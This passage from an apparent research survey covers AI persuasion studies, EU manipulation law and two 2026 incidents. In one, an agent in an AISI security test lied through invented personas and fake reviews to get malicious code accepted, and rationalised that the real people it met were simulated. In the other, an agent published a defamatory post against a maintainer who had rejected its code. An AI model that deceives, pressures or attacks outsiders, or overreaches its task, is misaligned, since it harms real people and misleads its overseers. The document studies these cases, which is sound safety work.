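- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

The covert chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two answers, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation's effect was about 11 times as large by the first measure and 21 times as large by the second, but the covert effect was tiny by both.

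The covert chatbot had to wait for the user to raise the policy, and most people rarely ask a chatbot about one economic policy. The open conversation put the arguments in front of everyone, and it came at the end of the experiment, so its effect had less time to fade. The result mostly shows how much persuasion depends on getting people to have the conversation, not that arguments are less persuasive when the speaker hides its purpose. For this reason, Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

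### Why real-world effects look small

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Laboratory studies measure almost only acceptance, because participants have already agreed to read the message. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), for example, seven models outperformed campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people, but a campaign would still have to get voters to start a conversation with the model.

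*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Of the voters it texted, 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters texted, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations. If each long conversation moved a voter by 10 points, the average change across all 10,000 would be at most about 0.03 points.

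AI's advantage also narrows because campaigns have to pay to reach people, even though generating the text costs almost nothing. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an LLM, compared with $100 through traditional campaigning.

Tadepalli goes further and argues that laboratory persuasion doesn't carry over to the real world. He thinks persuasion is easier in experiments because participants are willing, hold their views loosely and treat the AI as a trusted source. Trust in the AI can't explain everything, since people in the experiments with debaters didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, and it still did better than the humans.

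Some of his election evidence is also weak. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and then did worse than the polls predicted, but advertisements are different from conversations, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Even the texting campaigns were experimenting with AI to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

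He also points to covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. That fits the idea that attention is the limiting factor. But these operations used older models and OpenAI caught them, and a successful one might be harder to find. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly notes in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) that known cases of misuse don't show how effective AI influence is.

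The effect of a persuasive conversation fades. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the human persuaders' effect nor any effect on donations was still detectable. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A campaign that talks to voters in spring would need to talk to them again before an autumn election, and we don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

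Changing someone's opinion may also not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that information-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to take political action. So the best strategy for changing someone's opinion may not be the best one for getting them to sign a petition.

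Costello and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked people to write a social media post and say how likely they were to share it. After the model argued against a theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Claude and Grok both raised belief by more than 20 points when they argued for a theory, but the share willing to publish a supporting post rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.

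The effects could also be larger than those measured so far. Linch notes that ethical rules keep researchers from testing what a determined manipulator would do, and that published studies lag behind the newest models. He still places current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in general, because he gives more weight to how little AI persuasion he sees in the world.

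Getting people's attention matters less in some settings, such as scams, than in elections. To change a result, a campaign usually has to persuade thousands of uninterested people. A scammer who texts 10,000 people and gets 170 replies may need only one of those who replied to send money.

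## Agents outside games: incidents with real people, and the rules on manipulation

In two incidents in 2026, LLM agents tried and failed to pressure volunteer maintainers of public software into accepting their code. One agent, which was taking a security test, invented people and lied to a maintainer, although nobody had told it to deceive. The other had a combative persona file and published a personal attack on the maintainer who had rejected its code.

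### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, a figure Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. The other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

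In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a public project that it seems to have wrongly connected with the challenge. It then used false identities to press the maintainer to approve the change. When an outsider warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it from one account and praised the code from another, posing as an independent reviewer. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which the agent plans to delay the second message so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

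SC Media reports that the outsider was a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The agent used one persona for the false denial and another for the fake review. It invented both while working out how to get the code approved, without a tone selector or persona prompt.

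AISI's instructions explain only part of this. The task was to solve the challenge, and nothing in it called for deception. But AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get around security). In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole cause.

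The nine Mythos 5 runs weren't fully independent either. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Nine out of 43 may therefore overstate how often the model would start such behaviour by itself.

### Did the agent think the maintainer was real?

Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas" and often said they were simulated. If it had good reason to think so, the incident would look more like a bluff in a game. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools, so nothing the models did could affect real people.

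Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary and continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not described an attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

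Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked. The mismatch in the other six resembles the gap that Han and colleagues found between models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour, but with much more serious consequences. Mythos 5 would usually have given the right answer if a developer had asked whether the attack was acceptable, so asking alone would not have revealed that it often attacked.

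The researchers also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model favours conclusions that let it carry on with its task. They point out that every clearly invalid reason supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, and that Mythos 5 gave more such reasons than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Still, it isn't absurd for a model in a simulated network to suspect that the people it meets are simulated too. The continued attacks after the added evidence are harder to excuse. The researchers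 had no access to details of the models' training and acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

Bad reasoning of this kind can also mislead whoever supervises the agent. In an earlier incident at Anthropic, a program that checked transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

### How other models behaved

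Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, each with a way to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main explanation found in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
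| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A model can have a low rate for reasons other than restraint. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it expected the attack to be impractical, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attempt it.

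The later Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may have recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra is also difficult to judge, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the model's behaviour in the original incident severe. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. By then it had restricted internet access and added live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

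### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The second agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an LLM act continuously through its own accounts. In February 2026 it submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) recounts.

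Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, gives two reasons for the rejection. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, and he had written up this task to give beginners practice. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making.

The post attacking Shambaugh was about 1,100 words long and included invented facts. These may not have been lies, since LLMs often make up details without any sign of a plan. The post's purpose seems clearer, because Shambaugh describes it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

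The agent's post didn't change his decision, but it did persuade some readers. He estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked to its post instead of to his account of the incident. People who comment aren't typical readers, so this is only a rough measure of how convincing the post was.

### What the persona file asked for

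The agent's anonymous operator came forward a few days later, and Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, published the operator's statement and the agent's persona file, which OpenClaw calls SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, support free speech and "call things out". One section reads "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you. Push back when necessary."

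The file contained no instruction to retaliate, investigate anyone or publish accusations. It included the phrase "charm over cruelty", and its "only real rule" began with "Don't be an asshole." So the post fits some of the file's lines and conflicts with others.

The operator's other instructions matter as much as the character. The operator had told the agent to blog often about its work and to document its dealings on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". So the agent was playing a character that shouldn't back down, and it could publish on its blog without anyone checking its drafts.

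That combination fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a persona affects behaviour most consistently when its wording matches an available action. An agent with a blog can easily act on "Push back". But nobody has published a comparison with the same agent and a milder file, so the size of the persona's effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by recreating the rejection many times in a closed environment and counting how often the agent attacks the maintainer with each of three files: the original, OpenClaw's default, and the original without its "Don't stand down" section.

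It is also unclear who wrote the file. The default version tells the agent that the file is "yours to evolve", so the agent could edit its own character. The operator claims not to know when the lines about standing firm and free speech appeared. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like AI text.

We also don't know for certain that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that it wrote and published the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an AI. The evidence for autonomy is that the code submission, the attack and a later apology all came within one continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, and that the agent produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have. But nobody can verify what the anonymous operator says, and there are no logs of what the agent did outside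 GitHub. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so we don't know which one wrote the attack.

The operator said their only response to the criticism was to tell the agent "you should act more professional". The operator apologised but never explained why the agent kept running for six more days, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*.

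The Rathbun incident is therefore moderate evidence that a fairly ordinary persona prompt can contribute to aggression against a real person. The Mythos 5 incident is better evidence that an agent can choose to deceive without such a prompt, because AISI has the full transcripts and others could rerun the situation.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers selling them, putting them into service and using them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A system is banned only if it meets all the conditions in the table.

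The table shows how they apply to a tone selector like Revac_8's, first in an online game of Mafia with human players and then in an agent that sells used cars to the public.

| Condition | Mafia game | Car sales |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Yes, when it picks a confused manner to hide that it is Mafia | Not just by sounding warm or firm; yes, if it acts confused to avoid a question about faulty brakes |
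| The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, because the votes are misinformed but the players chose a game of bluffing | Probably, if the buyer never learns about the brakes |
| Someone therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | Yes, if they vote out a villager | Yes, if they would have refused the car |
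| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone | No, they lose a game | Yes for dangerous brakes; probably not for overpaying by $20 |

The game agent doesn't meet the last condition, so the ban doesn't apply, however well the agent lies. The ban could apply if people were playing for large sums of money. It even more clearly doesn't apply to the contest Revac_8 won, because only agents played.

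The sales agent's tone selector might be legal when it picks a friendly tone for an honest offer and illegal when it picks one to keep a buyer from asking about the brakes. The Act's introductory text says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Someone checking a sales agent would therefore have to look at what it told people and what they lost, as well as the tones it can choose from.

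A developer who meant no harm can still break the ban, because an effect on behaviour is enough to meet the second condition. But it is arguable whether "purposefully" covers an agent that starts deceiving without being asked. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that a system can be covered even if it learned manipulative techniques in training without its developer intending it.

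Many smaller deceptions in sales are already illegal under EU consumer law, which bans misleading claims and omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy. That law doesn't require significant harm, so an invented rival buyer, like those in the EvoEmo dialogues, would be easier to challenge under it than under Article 5.

The ban would be an awkward fit for both incidents, because Article 5 as worded seems hard to apply to an attempt that fails to produce a decision. Mythos 5 clearly used deceptive techniques, but the maintainer refused the code, and Shambaugh didn't change his mind either.

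### Manipulation at scale

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, covers what a model makes possible rather than how one product treats its users. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The chapter describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign.

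The largest AI companies have treated persuasion differently in their own safety frameworks:

- **Google DeepMind** added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, leading to severe harm on a large scale.
- **OpenAI** made persuasion one of its tracked risks in 2023, then removed it from the framework in April 2025. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.
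- **Anthropic** did not include a persuasion threshold in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it published in February 2026. It relies on usage rules against influence operations and on its constitution, a document that tells Claude not to deceive or manipulate people.

A threshold for persuasion requires a company to measure how persuasive a model is before release and to add protections if the model exceeds the threshold. The threshold is hard to set because a model that changes many opinions in experiments may still have little effect on an election.

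Rules of conduct apply to a single conversation, so they cover cases that a threshold for large-scale harm would miss. The incident at AISI involved a few people and would probably not have counted as large-scale manipulation, but it broke Anthropic's rule against deceiving people. However, a model may not follow such rules. Mythos 5 could often state correctly that an attack was wrong in the same situations where it attacked.

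### Should models be allowed to deceive in games?

One argument for allowing agents to lie in games is that the players consent to it. People who play Mafia expect the others to lie and would find the game pointless if they didn't. Similarly, Anthropic's constitution applies its honesty rules to sincere statements, not to role-play that a user has set up. Claude may therefore falsely claim to be a villager in such a game, but it may not tell a real buyer that it has inspected a car's brakes when it hasn't.

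Games are also useful for research, because researchers can check statements against what the speaker knew. A model that refused to lie in games would be harder to study. Teams whose Mafia agents avoided lying found that such models also make poor opponents.

A ban also might not make models honest elsewhere. In work by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, agents playing ordinary characters misled buyers and sellers about their price limits, and AISI never gave Mythos 5 permission to lie.

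Part of the case against is that an LLM trained on rewards that take no account of truth might also disregard truth in other tasks. Jin and colleagues' policy and the Stackelberg Speaker both learned from such rewards. The models that Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned on questionnaire answers offer some support, since they lied more in a different task, though perhaps partly at random. A more informative test would be to train a model to win at Werewolf and count its lies in bargaining before and after the training.

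Consent also has to cover everyone involved. The users of r/ChangeMyView had not agreed to any game, regardless of what the Zurich researchers had told their bots.

Permission to deceive in games is safe only if the model can tell when it is in one. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded on poor evidence that a real maintainer was part of the exercise, and all its mistakes gave it reason to continue. A rule such as "you may deceive simulated people" would give a model with this bias another reason to decide that the people in its way are simulated.

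Allowing deception therefore seems reasonable when a person has explicitly set up the game and everyone affected knows they are playing. The permission should come from that person's instructions, never from the model's guess about whether its surroundings are real. Rewarding a general-purpose model for successful lies is much harder to justify, especially if it will later sell things or work unsupervised. Jin and colleagues' design avoids some of that risk because a separate network picks the tactics, and a developer can leave that network out of every product except the game.
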